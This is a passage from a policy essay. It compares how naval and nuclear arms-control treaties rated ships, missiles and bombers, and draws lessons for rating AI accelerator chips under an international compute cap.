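Other navies had some means of checking, because the 1930 treaty required countries to report the length, beam (width) and average draft (depth below the waterline) of each ship. Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American identification sheet, gives 630 feet, 59 feet 9 inches and 14 feet 9 inches. A box of that size would displace about 15,900 tons. A fast cruiser's hull fills a little over half of such a box, so 8,500 tons looks reasonable. The false number was probably the draft, which later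 histories put at about 18 feet. On a hull this size each extra foot adds roughly 750 tons, so the difference would explain the whole excess. Draft is much harder to judge from a photograph than length or beam. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of about 30 percent by misreporting draft, and that anything larger would become increasingly obvious.

Foreign experts noticed that the *Mogami*s carried too many guns for their supposed size. Some took this as a sign that the ships were unseaworthy, but it was also a sign that the official tonnage was false. The American sheet of October 1942 lists 8,500 tons as "official" and 14,000 as "estimated". The estimate was probably too high, though it is not directly comparable with the 11,000 tons in the table because Japan had by then fitted heavier guns. Reliable figures came only after the war, from Japanese records.

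In the *Lexington* case, other powers knew how the United States read the treaty and could disagree. The United States could not make good aircraft carriers out of two unfinished battlecruisers within the limit of 33,000 tons, so it argued that it could also use a clause allowing up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack on ships that the treaty let a power retain. According to Naval Gazing, the Navy listed both ships at 33,000 tons with an asterisk for nearly their entire careers.

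A ship can also be overweight because of an honest mistake. A designer estimates the weight of thousands of parts years before a shipyard assembles them, and the estimate can be wrong in either direction. The American cruiser *Pensacola* came out about 900 tons under her limit because her designers had been too careful. The treaties allowed for such errors by requiring a second report at completion, when the owner would know the real figure. An owner who discovered an error but still reported the old figure was committing fraud.

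By that test both *Gorizia* and the *Mogami*s were frauds, though error contributed to both. Japan's designers seem to have expected about 9,500 tons, so they knew from the start about the first 1,000 tons of excess. The rest accumulated during construction. The treaties also gave navies little reason to admit excess tonnage, because they allowed no tolerance for small overruns. A navy that reported a 10,200-ton cruiser would have been admitting a violation.

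### What a chip's rating has to specify

An accelerator's speed varies with its conditions much as a ship's weight varies with its load. A treaty would need to fix at least the following:

| Condition | What the parties have to write down |
|---|---|
| Unit of counting | Whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it are one operation or two |
| Number format | Bit length of the numbers going in, and of the running total |
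| Sparsity | Dense operation, or credit for skipping zeros |
| Clock | The advertised speed, the highest the chip allows, or the average over a run of stated length |
| Power limit | Watts per chip, and whether the owner can change the setting |
| Cooling | Air or liquid, and at what temperature |
| Software | Versions of the firmware, driver, compiler and mathematical libraries |

The first row is the chip equivalent of using metric tons instead of treaty tons, which differ by only 1.6 percent. The US formula counts a multiplication and its addition as two operations, so a party that counted them as one would halve its figures.

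The clock shows how far a figure can move with the same chip, format and software. The fastest version of the H100 has 132 processing blocks, and each can perform 4,096 dense 16-bit operations per tick of the clock. Nvidia's figure assumes 1.83 billion ticks per second:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

The H100's figure of 989 trillion operations per second assumes a clock of 1.83 billion ticks per second. At 1.40 billion ticks, the same formula gives 757 trillion, and TPP falls from about 15,800 to about 12,100. The chip constantly changes its clock to stay within its temperature and power limits. The standard power limit is 700 watts, and an operator can lower it with a single command. Even at the standard limit, the clock often drops below 1.83 billion under heavy load, so the 989 trillion is a bit like standard displacement. Few H100s, if any, sustain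 it in real work, but it is still useful for comparison if the parties calculate every other chip's figure in the same way.

If the parties calculate the rating from the design, they need only the first four rows of the table, plus some assurance that the maker has described the design truthfully. If they measure it, they need all seven rows, because a hot room or an old driver can lower a chip's measured speed. The run rules for industry benchmarks cover some of these conditions.

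The power limit could become as contentious as fuel was in 1921. If the parties tested all chips at the same low wattage, the less efficient designs would lose the most speed and get the lowest ratings. A country with plenty of electricity could then buy more of those chips under its cap and run them at full power. China would probably gain from this, since Huawei has to use older manufacturing processes than Nvidia does. Testing each chip at the highest power its maker supports would remove this advantage, if the stated maximum is accurate.

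The Admiralty's answers of 1931 suggest that the parties should define the rating condition in numbers wherever they can. A test at 700 watts with coolant at 30 degrees leaves much less room for interpretation than one under "normal cooling", a phrase as open as "provisions for crew" was.

### Chips already installed

Negotiators might be tempted to copy the Washington rule, letting each side keep its own figures for chips it already has and applying the common definition only to new models. That would spare them an argument about old ones.

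The amounts at stake would be much larger than in 1922. If a cap just fit a country's 1 million H100s at the standard clock of 1.83 billion ticks per second, a national figure based on 1.40 billion would make room for about 307,000 more. The United States would probably gain more from this at first, because American companies own far more of the chips now in use. China's figures would be harder to check, since Huawei publishes less about its chips than Nvidia does.

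A low national figure would also discourage replacement. Scrapping a chip frees only the points it was using, so an owner with underrated chips would have a reason to keep them running as long as possible. The Washington powers limited this kind of problem by scheduling the replacement of capital ships, generally after twenty years. Accelerators wear out or become uneconomic much sooner, perhaps after five to seven years, so a bad exception would not last as long.

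The case for an exception is also weaker for chips than for ships. To re-rate an old fleet, a navy had to redo the calculation for each ship or class, often from records made under a different system. Under a treaty with type ratings, the parties need only one new figure for each model. They could still make allowance for existing chips by giving a country that starts above the cap a few years to come down. They would then negotiate openly over how much excess to tolerate, while both sides used the same ratings.

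## Rating a type by the most it has been shown to do

A navy could work out a ship's standard displacement by adding up the weights of its parts, but the number of warheads a missile can carry depends on how heavy the warheads are, how far they have to fly, and how much of the payload goes to the machinery that aims and releases them. A foreign government can see little of this from outside, but it can watch flight tests. START's negotiators therefore rated future missile types mainly by their test record. A new type counted for the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in any test. A *reentry vehicle* is the part of a missile that brings one warhead back down through the atmosphere.

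An accelerator could be rated the same way, by the highest speed on record for that model at an agreed task. This is attractive because nobody has to agree on what makes a chip fast. But the method suits chips much less well than missiles, mainly because engineers can set a new record inside a closed building and tell no one.

### Missiles that already existed

START's rules for counting warheads are in Article III, paragraph 4. Subparagraph (a) assigns each missile type that the two sides already had when they signed the warhead number listed in the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding, regardless of the type's test record.

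Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had settled nearly all of these numbers in the joint statement from their Washington summit, published by the Reagan Library (1987). The table compares some of them with the highest numbers tested by 1979, which the two governments had recorded in an earlier treaty, SALT II (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979).

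| Missile type | Most reentry vehicles tested by 1979 | Warheads agreed in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land-based) | 7 | 3 |
| Poseidon (US, submarine) | 14 | 10 |
| Trident I (US, submarine) | 7 | 8 |
| SS-17 (Soviet, land-based) | 4 | 4 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land-based) | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 (Soviet, land-based) | 6 | 6 |
| SS-N-18 (Soviet, submarine) | 7 | 7 |

START kept all the 1987 numbers except the SS-N-18's, which was lowered to 3 after the Soviet Union gave assurances that it had refitted every missile of that type to carry fewer warheads.

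The agreed number was the same as the tested maximum for these Soviet missiles, but not for the American ones. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. Its 500 Minuteman IIIs in 1990 counted as 1,500 warheads at three each. At seven each, they would have counted as 3,500, more than half of START's total limit of 6,000.

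The negotiators had argued about this the day before the summit statement came out, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987). Under the Soviet draft, flight testing would determine the warhead numbers for existing missiles. Paul Nitze's American team wanted the treaty to list the numbers and inspectors to check them. Admiral John Howe suggested a Soviet inspector could pick an American submarine and ask about the missile in tube number 8. The Americans would then take that missile to a facility where the inspector could confirm it had no more warheads than the treaty permitted.

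Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, replied that this would work only while relations were good. The United States could test its MX missile with 12 or 14 warheads, declare it at 10, and then add the others if tensions rose, having already shown that the missile could deliver them. Arms controllers call this *breakout*, a rapid move past a treaty's limits using a capability a party already has.

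The Americans got their list. The statement from the next summit, in Moscow, confirmed the numbers for existing types and dealt with new types separately (Reagan Library, 1988). The final treaty applied the Soviet criterion of flight testing only to new types. New START, which counted the warheads actually aboard, went further in the direction Howe had suggested.

### New missiles and the 40-percent rule

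Under subparagraph (b), a new type counted for the maximum number of reentry vehicles in any of its flight tests. A missile with several reentry vehicles usually carries them on a platform that turns and adjusts its course before releasing each one. Subparagraph (c) therefore defined the number tested as the reentry vehicles released plus the number of times the missile went through the release procedure in the same flight without releasing anything. If a platform released three and then repeated the procedure four more times without a release, the missile counted as tested with seven. Without this rule, engineers could have rehearsed a seven-warhead attack with a missile that counted for only three.

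Decoys and other devices meant to confuse missile defences might be released in much the same way as reentry vehicles, but releasing them did not add to the number, provided that the two procedures differed.

Under subparagraph (d), each reentry vehicle counts as one warhead. According to the US government's official commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a "warhead" in START is only a unit of account, so a missile can count as having more warheads than it carries.

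The test record alone would have left a large loophole, since a party could test a big missile with only a few reentry vehicles and get a low rating. The 40-percent rule in subparagraph (b) set a minimum. If t is the largest number tested, W is the missile's throw-weight and w is the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, the number attributed is

a = the larger of t and (0.4 × W ÷ w, rounded down)

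Take a new missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 300 kilograms. Forty percent of 4,000 is 1,600, and 1,600 ÷ 300 = 5.33, so the missile counts for at least 5 warheads. If its owner has tested it with three, it counts for five. If its owner has tested it with six, it counts for six. (Read literally, the treaty's wording would turn a result of exactly 5 into 4, because it calls for the nearest integer *smaller* than the result.)

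Suppose this missile can really carry six reentry vehicles, but its owner tests it with only three and then deploys 200 missiles. The test record gives 600 warheads, and the 40-percent rule gives 1,000. The true capacity is 1,200, so the rule recovers two-thirds of the capacity the owner tried to hide.

The official commentary also explains the choice of 40 percent. Modern missiles use roughly half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the dispensing mechanism. The Soviet Union pointed out that some of its less efficient designs might use less than half for reentry vehicles, and insisted on 40 percent so that no missile would count for more than it could carry. At 50 percent, the missile in the example would have had a minimum of 6.

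Both inputs to the formula needed rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* describes START's separate protocol for determining the throw-weight of each type. The weight of the reentry vehicle still came from testing, so the owner had some influence over it. If the owner had tested nothing lighter than 500 kilograms, the same missile would have had a minimum of only 3. But the owner would then never have tested that missile with the lighter reentry vehicles it needed to carry more than 3.

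The formula was based on a familiar kind of payload. If a new missile with several reentry vehicles had a front section of a "fundamentally new design", the parties had to decide in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, START's consultative commission, whether the 40-percent rule applied. Until they agreed, the missile counted for the highest number tested. Every missile therefore always had a rating, but the owner of an under-tested missile gained from delay. The treaty limited this advantage by allowing each side only two new types of this kind.

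The negotiators never managed to define "fundamentally new", so they listed what would not qualify. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, a front section was not fundamentally new if it had the essential features of an existing design, if it had a mechanism that released reentry vehicles toward different aim points one after another, or if the missile's last stage released them this way. The other side also had to be able to confirm the novelty by its own means, such as satellites and radar.

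The parties made one exception by name, for the Soviet SS-11. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles that could not go to separate targets, but each SS-11 counted as carrying one warhead. The exception did not extend to future missiles, so a new type with the same arrangement would have counted as carrying three.

Article V barred both sides from testing or deploying a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it, and from raising that number later. This partly answered Akhromeyev's objection. A side that had tested a new missile with five reentry vehicles could still secretly build a platform for eight, but it could not lawfully test whether the platform worked.

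### The silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, had a cruder version of the same rule. It limited the launchers of missiles with *MIRVs*, multiple reentry vehicles that can each go to a different target, but did not cap total warheads. If a party had ever tested a missile type with two or more of these vehicles, every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if the party had also tested it with only one. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

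Launchers were counted the same way. Once a party had developed and tested one kind of launcher for a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that kind counted. This caused a problem for the Soviet Union at two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Fred Iklé told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in autumn 1976 that the two fields had 180 launchers, all of the kind the Americans associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. But some of them held the older SS-11, and American intelligence had no hard evidence of how many held each missile. Soviet negotiators said that more of the launchers held missiles without MIRVs than with them, and wanted the two fields treated as a special case.

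The Soviet Union did not get an exemption. The final text counts every launcher in both areas as MIRVed. These 180 launchers took up 22 percent of the 820 launchers each side was allowed for MIRVed land-based missiles, although by the Soviet account more than 90 of the 180 held missiles without MIRVs. This was a large concession, but it meant that neither side had to establish what was in each silo, and the Soviet Union could not gain by secretly replacing old missiles with new ones.

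Chips could cause the same dispute. If a sealed server design can hold either of two accelerator models, and inspectors aren't allowed to open it, the parties could count every such server as holding the faster model. An owner that found the resulting count too high could offer to let inspectors look inside.

### The highest recorded speed of a chip

To apply START's rule to accelerators, the parties would first choose a task, such as training a specified language model on 64 chips in the agreed standard condition. A type's rating would be its highest throughput per chip in any valid run. If the best run for a type reached 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, every chip of that type would count as 400.

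The result would also reflect the chip's memory, which TPP leaves out, so the parties would not have to agree on how to weight memory.

Unlike a missile's payload, a chip's speed on a given task often improves after deployment, as engineers write better software for it. If the rating rises with each new record, a party can break the treaty without acquiring more chips. Suppose a country holds 1 million chips rated at 400, under a cap of 420 million. If an engineer then reaches 440 on that type of chip, the country's total rises to 440 million, and it has to retire about 45,500 chips.

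START avoided this by forbidding any increase in the number of warheads attributed to a missile type, but it could do so only because it also forbade testing the missile with more warheads than that. If chip ratings were frozen while software kept making the chips faster, the same cap would gradually allow more computing. With software gains of 10 percent a year, a chip would do a third more work after three years than its rating implied.

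One possible compromise is to close the record at a set point, as SALT II did for the one new type of light land-based missile it let each side develop. That missile's record closed after its 25th launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. A chip treaty could close the record a year after a model goes on sale, and the parties could set the cap a little lower to allow for later gains. But a chip with immature software would get a low rating and improve a great deal afterwards, so its maker would have a reason to delay its best programming until the record had closed.

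Good results would also be much easier to hide than a missile test. A long-range missile flies thousands of kilometres in view of foreign radars and broadcasts technical data. The 1987 summit statement called for a ban on encrypting that data and for full access to it. A chip run produces nothing that a foreign government can observe from a distance, except perhaps the electricity use of a whole building.

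A cap would give both American and Chinese makers a reason to hide good results, but the Chinese makers could do so more easily. Nvidia sells to customers worldwide, many of whom publish their results, so the H100's record is probably close to the best it can do. Huawei sells mainly in China, so the 910C's rating could end up being whatever Huawei and its customers chose to reveal.

The United States might respond by obtaining 910Cs, tuning the software and publishing the results, which would raise China's total. The parties would have to decide whose runs count. START's negotiators faced a similar problem because Britain was buying Trident II missiles from the United States and could test them with any number of warheads. The American negotiators said British tests would not change the number attributed to the American Trident II. They also said any missile launched from US soil would count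 as an American one, and the Soviet side accepted this.

If a chip treaty likewise counted only runs on the parties' own territory, an American company could do its best tuning in a data centre in, say, Norway, and those results would not count towards the chip's rating.

Even an honestly reported record may be a poor guide to typical speed. If one missile releases ten reentry vehicles, others with the same platform presumably can too, but chip speeds vary continuously, and the best result depends partly on the number of runs. Suppose two models are equally fast, with results normally distributed around the same average and a standard deviation of 3 percent. The best of 10 runs averages about 4.6 percent above the mean, and the best of 1,000 averages about 9.7 percent above it. A model tested 1,000 times would therefore be rated nearly 5 percent higher, on average, than one tested 10 times,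 only because it was tested more.

The parties could reduce this effect by requiring long runs on many chips, or by averaging the ten best results from different operators. They would still have to decide how to rate a chip model with only three results.

### A floor from the hardware design

The equivalent of the 40-percent rule would be a minimum that the parties calculate from the chip's design, using the peak throughput that follows from its arithmetic units and its clock. If P is this peak, b is the best recorded run and k is an agreed fraction, the rating is

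r = the larger of b and k × P

Large training runs often achieve about 40 percent of an H100's peak, since the chips have to wait for memory and for each other, so k = 0.4 is a plausible starting point. If a chip has a peak of 800 trillion operations per second and can really do 340 trillion, but its owner has shown only runs of 200 trillion, the floor is 0.4 × 800 = 320 trillion. For 500,000 such chips, in trillions of operations per second, the declared runs would give a total of 100 million and the floor gives 160 million, fairly close to the true 170 million.

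No real run can exceed P, so the true speed is at most 1/k times the rating. A party can therefore understate a chip's speed by at most a factor of 2.5 when k is 0.4, and 1.25 when k is 0.8. Setting k to 1 removes the incentive to hide anything, because test results no longer affect the rating. But the parties would then rate chips by their design alone, much as TPP does, and lose the information about memory that made testing attractive.

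The United States and China would probably argue about k as the United States and the Soviet Union argued about 40 percent. If Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, its chips may achieve a smaller share of their peak. If k is 0.4, a chip that achieves only 30 percent would count for a third too much. China could make the old Soviet argument that no item should count for more than it can do, and the United States could answer that the software will improve.

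The floor also requires a design that the formula fits. Chips that compute with light or analogue currents may have no clear number of operations per clock tick. START's provisional rule would count such a chip at its best recorded run until the consultative commission reached a decision, which would reward the owner for stalling. Counting it at the highest rating of any existing model, in line with BIS's 2025 presumption, would instead encourage the owner to settle the rating quickly.

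### Banning runs above the rating

START's ban on testing above the attributed number would be hard to apply to chips because testing a chip is not clearly different from using it. A navy can keep a missile for decades without launching it, but a data centre runs its chips all day. Any training job could set a new record, so a literal ban would limit the speed of all work.

The limit would also make the chips much slower. Suppose the H100 had a rating of 400 trillion operations per second, against a peak of 989 trillion at a clock speed of 1.83 GHz. Programs use different shares of the peak, so to be certain of never exceeding the rating, an operator would have to lower the clock to about 0.74 GHz, where the peak itself is 400 trillion. A job that used 40 percent of the peak would then run at only 160 trillion, or somewhat more if the memory kept up better at the lower clock speed. Few operators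 would accept that, and inspectors would have trouble catching those who ignored the limit.

A ban that covered only the agreed task would achieve little, because engineers could easily obey it by tuning their software on a slightly different language model instead of the official one.

The ban makes more sense if the rating comes from the peak. Better software cannot push a chip past its peak, so operators could improve their programs freely. The parties would only have to forbid changes that raise the peak, such as new firmware that allows a faster clock or turns on arithmetic units the maker had left off. Those units most resemble the extra warheads that worried Akhromeyev. If a maker ships a chip with a quarter of its units turned off and later turns them on with an update, the peak rises by a third on every such chip the country owns. The parties could guard against this by rating the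 chip with all its units on, unless the maker had disabled them in a way no update can reverse.

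## Ratings deliberately set above or below the real load

START's rule for new missiles was meant to reflect how much each type could carry, based on its test record. For bombers, the negotiators chose numbers that both sides knew were too low. They also let each side lower the rating of some missiles if it removed warheads and made them hard to put back. A chip treaty would attract similar requests, such as counting a chip for less because its owner only runs finished models on it or because its maker has switched part of it off.

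### Bombers at a discount

A heavy bomber can carry bombs, short-range missiles or long-range nuclear cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that the crew can release far from the target.

| Aircraft under START | Warheads counted | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| US bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, first 150 | 10 | 20 |
| Soviet bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, first 180 | 8 | 16 |
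| Other nuclear bombers, either side | 1 | 16 or more |

The ratings and the maximum loads of 20 and 16 are in the US State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. The last capacity figure, which covers bombs and short-range missiles, comes from the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

After the first 150 or 180, each bomber with cruise missiles counted as the largest number of missiles that any aircraft of its type and variant was equipped to carry. (A *variant* is a version of a type that differs too little to count as a new type.) An extra B-52G would have counted as 12. Some B-52Hs were equipped for 12 missiles and others for 20, so an extra B-52H would have counted as 20 unless the United States declared the two versions as separate variants. According to the official commentary from the Federation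 of American Scientists, this rule was a compromise to ease Soviet worries about undercounting.

The thresholds limited how many cruise missiles could escape the count. If N bombers get the discount, each can carry c missiles and each counts as r, the treaty misses at most N × (c − r):

United States: 150 × (20 − 10) = 1,500

Soviet Union: 180 × (16 − 8) = 1,440

The two sides thus had different ratings and different quotas but nearly the same allowance for uncounted weapons.

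The United States had pushed for the discount. Pifer (2010), in *New START*, gives the American reasons: bombers are slower than missiles, their crews can turn back, and they have to get past air defences, which START did not limit. A land-based missile can fly between the two countries in about half an hour, while a bomber takes many hours. Bombers are therefore poorly suited to a surprise attack on the other side's missiles, and the negotiators wanted to discourage weapons suited to such an attack. The United States also had more to gain from the discount, since in September 1990 bombers accounted for 2,353 of its 10,563 attributed warheads but only 855 of the Soviet Union's 10,271.

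The discount made START's cuts look larger than they were. The Congressional Budget Office's *Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty* (1990) examined the American draft when Moscow had apparently not yet accepted the figure of 10. If the United States modernised its forces as much as the draft allowed, its available warheads would fall from about 11,800 to about 8,900. That is a cut of a quarter, although people often described START as a cut of half. In this scenario the United States would buy 132 B-2 bombers, which would count as 132 warheads in total.

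START restricted how a side could use the points it saved. Missiles could account for at most 4,900 of the 6,000 attributed warheads, so the other 1,100 were available only for bombers.

### Taking warheads off missiles

*Downloading* means lowering the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile type by loading fewer on each missile. The danger is that the owner may put the removed warheads back. If a missile's platform has places for three reentry vehicles but carries only one, a crew can add two more without building anything new.

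START therefore attached conditions:

| | Minuteman III | Other existing types |
|---|---|---|
| Total reduction | Up to 1,250 warheads, including other types | At most 500 of the 1,250, from no more than two types |
| Reduction per missile | No separate limit (it started at 3) | At most 4 |
| Destroy and replace the platform | Always | If the reduction is more than 2 |
| Different loads on the same type | Never at one missile base | Never at one missile base, or on submarines based on the same ocean |

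If the United States cut all 500 of its Minuteman IIIs from three warheads to one, it would use 1,000 of its 1,250-warhead allowance for such cuts. The Soviet Union had already used much of its own allowance on the submarine missile SS-N-18, which it had cut from seven warheads to three before signing the treaty. Each deployed SS-N-18 counted as four warheads against the allowance, so the 224 missiles used 896 and left 354 for other types.

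The limit of 1,250 also capped the damage from cheating. A side at the 6,000 limit that put every removed warhead back would have 7,250 attributed warheads, 21 percent over that limit.

Keeping missiles with different loads at separate bases made inspections simpler. If some missiles at a base were allowed three warheads and others only one, the owner could claim that an overloaded missile was one of those allowed three. When all the missiles at a base had the same rating, an inspector who found one carrying more warheads than that rating knew it was a violation.

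Other clauses stopped a side from regaining the warheads elsewhere. If a side downloaded a land-based missile other than the Minuteman III, it could not give any new land-based type a higher rating than the lowest one it had created this way. The same rule applied to submarine missiles. The Soviet Union could not download its SS-18 at all, presumably because a missile that large would always have room to put the warheads back.

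### Why New START counted real loads

By 2009, START's missile ratings were far above the real loads. According to Pifer, the United States had more than 5,900 attributed warheads that July but deployed about 2,200. Russia had almost 3,900 attributed warheads, and most analysts thought it deployed 2,600 to 2,700.

Some of the American excess came from empty silos. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States had removed its last Peacekeeper missiles by 2005 but did not destroy their 50 silos, so START still counted each one as holding a loaded missile. At the Peacekeeper's original rating of 10, the empty silos would add 500 nonexistent warheads to the count.

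The Trident II submarine missile was a bigger problem. It counted as eight warheads under START, but most carried fewer, and the Navy wanted to put different numbers on different missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* estimated from the first New START data that 288 submarine missiles carried about 1,152 warheads, an average of four each. At eight each, they would have counted as 2,304, well over New START's limit of 1,550 for missiles and bombers together. Lowering the rating to four would have corrected the total, but START's rules would then have barred any of the missiles from carrying more than four.

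New START instead counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. The two sides exchanged totals every six months, and each could inspect the other's deployed weapons ten times a year. On arrival, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried, then chose a missile at random and checked it. They could use radiation detectors to confirm that other objects on the front of the missile, such as decoys, were not nuclear.

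Checking even ten missiles a year can deter large-scale cheating. If one missile in ten had extra warheads, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one such missile, and twenty checks would have an 88 percent chance. If only one in a hundred did, ten checks would have about a 10 percent chance, but the cheater would also have gained much less.

The same method would have given zero for bombers, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard them. New START therefore kept a fixed rating of one warhead per bomber. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* calls this a "discounted" rating and justifies it with the old argument that bombers are not fast first-strike weapons. That argument supports a low number, but the choice of one was still arbitrary. Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, asked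 why it was not 10 or 12.

Ford (2010), in *The “New START” Agreement*, calculated how many weapons the rule could leave uncounted. The United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s, which could carry 20 weapons each, and 16 B-2s, which could carry 16 each. These 60 bombers counted as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136. Ford was disputing the White House's claim that the treaty cut arsenals by a third, though he did not think the undercount was dangerous.

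Kristensen estimated that the rule left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted. More seriously, he noticed that New START had no separate limit for missiles, so a country could use the points it saved on bombers to put more warheads on fast missiles, the weapons the discount was meant to discourage.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty let each side choose its own definition of what to count, and Russia left its bomber weapons out entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service. Only the United States counted every nuclear warhead at its bomber bases. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* attributed the U.S. method to the treaty itself when it criticized the New START rule as much more permissive.

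The bomber rule could also overcount. The first New START data included about 144 American bombers, but fewer than half had nuclear missions. The rest counted because they still had some equipment for nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that the bomber bases held 300 or fewer nuclear weapons, so the official figure of 144 undercounted the weapons even though it overcounted the nuclear bombers.

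Each government's position seems to have depended on how the ratings affected its own total. START's missile ratings inflated the American total much more than the Russian one, and the United States wanted actual warheads counted instead. American officials told Kristensen that they had also wanted to count actual bomber weapons, but Russia, which had more to hide there, refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers. Countries are likely to treat chip inspections the same way, welcoming them if the ratings overstate their chips and finding reasons to refuse them if the ratings understate them.

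### A discount for inference chips

If governments mainly fear the training of new, more capable models, they might agree to rate chips used for *inference* (running a finished AI model) below their real capacity, as START did with bombers. Hospitals and offices could then use AI heavily without taking up much of their country's cap.

One important weakness of the comparison is that a bomber is always slow, while many chips sold for inference can also train models, though less efficiently. Inference is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to produce many attempts at a task, and developers then train it on the results.

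A discount should therefore depend on the hardware, not on the owner's promises about its use. The parties could reserve it for chips without fast links to other chips, since large training runs need those links. START likewise rated a bomber by whether it was equipped for cruise missiles, and the other side had to be able to see the difference. If one bomber of a type was equipped for them, every bomber of that type counted as equipped unless it was visibly different. The two kinds also had to use separate air bases.

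A chip treaty could also copy START's limit on how many units get the discount. Suppose an inference chip has a TPP of 8,000 but counts as 4,000, and only a country's first 200,000 qualify. The discount then leaves at most 200,000 × 4,000 = 800 million TPP uncounted per country, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The parties would also need a separate limit on full-rated chips to avoid New START's flaw. Otherwise, a country could use the room that the discount leaves under its total limit to add 800 million TPP of H100s for training.

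### Disabled cores

Makers routinely sell chips with some parts switched off. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, but the fastest version uses 132 because few chips are made without defects. If a maker switched off half of the 132, the chip's peak speed would halve, and its owner would reasonably ask for half the rating.

Whether to agree to a lower rating for a chip with disabled blocks should depend on how the maker disabled them. *Firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, can keep blocks off. Disabling them this way is like removing warheads but leaving the platform in place, because new firmware can turn the blocks back on. Some buyers of AMD's three-core Phenom processors found that they could turn on the hidden fourth core from a settings menu. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a software limit on cryptocurrency mining. Within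 weeks, it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

The alternative is a *fuse*, a tiny link on the chip that the maker permanently breaks with an electric current. This is closer to destroying the platform, but only if the broken fuse turns the block off directly. In some designs, the firmware reads the fuse and then turns the block off, so altered firmware could ignore it. The other party would need to see enough of the design to know whether the fuse works directly or through firmware.

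START let a side remove up to two warheads from most missiles without destroying the platform. Putting them back takes trained crews and heavy equipment, one missile at a time, and satellites might detect the work. A chip treaty should probably give no credit for firmware limits, because an operator could send new firmware to 100,000 chips overnight without anyone outside the building seeing it.

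Even for fused chips, the parties could copy two of START's other safeguards. They could limit the total credit to about a fifth of the cap, in case someone finds a way around the fuses. They could also forbid keeping the full and restricted versions of a chip in the same data centre. The two versions would probably look identical from outside, so separate sites would help tell them apart, as separate bases did for missiles.

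### Older chips

A type rating already takes account of obsolescence, which owners of old chips might cite to ask for a discount. Under TPP, Nvidia's A100, from 2020, counts for less than a third of an H100. An A100 does not slow down much with age, but it uses more electricity than a newer chip for the same work.

If the parties halved the rating of chips over five years old, a country could buy used A100s and get the computing power of one H100 for about half the points. Countries with cheap electricity would benefit most.

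START gave no such discount for age or poor condition. The United States kept some of its oldest B-52s in storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, many without landing gear or working hydraulics. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these bombers still counted until the United States eliminated them under the treaty's procedures. The owner of an obsolete chip could likewise remove it from the count by destroying it.

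### When to measure instead

New START's method worked for missiles because a missile's load stays the same for months and inspectors can check it in one visit. It also helped that loads varied a lot within a type, so a single rating would have been badly wrong.

A chip's workload is more like a bomber's load, because an operator can stop a job before inspectors arrive and restart it after they leave. Inspectors could therefore find nothing on a single visit. Continuous monitoring would solve this, but a type rating is better for ordinary chips because it avoids the cost of monitoring and the risk to company secrets.

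The number of working blocks on a fused chip is more like a missile's load, because it should never change. Inspectors could pick chips at random and run their own short test on them, without seeing the owner's models or data. If a country declared 100,000 restricted chips and 1 percent of them actually ran at full speed, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those about 95 percent of the time. The sample would not need to be much larger for a million chips.

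The parties could let the owner choose between the two methods. Any chip would count at the full rating for its model by default, and an owner who wanted the lower figure would have to accept sampling. Inspectors would then need to visit only the sites where a country had asked for the lower figure.

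## Counting every unit equally or weighting by capability

The ratings described so far are meant to give stronger items higher numbers. The negotiators of the CFE Treaty instead counted every item as one and put their effort into defining the categories. They could have weighted items by capability, because military analysts on both sides had been scoring individual weapons for years.

### One tank, one count

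The treaty divided its parties into two groups, the NATO members and the members of the Warsaw Pact, and gave both groups the same ceilings. The text of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* allowed them 40 months from entry into force to come down to these numbers:

| Category | Ceiling per group | Most in active units |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 |
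| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit |

Arms controllers call the weapons in these five categories *treaty-limited equipment*. A battle tank, for example, is a tracked armoured vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 metric tons unladen and has a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can rotate fully. Unladen weight excludes crew, fuel, ammunition and removable armour. The negotiators set a standard condition for weighing vehicles, but they used the weight only to decide whether a vehicle counted as a tank.

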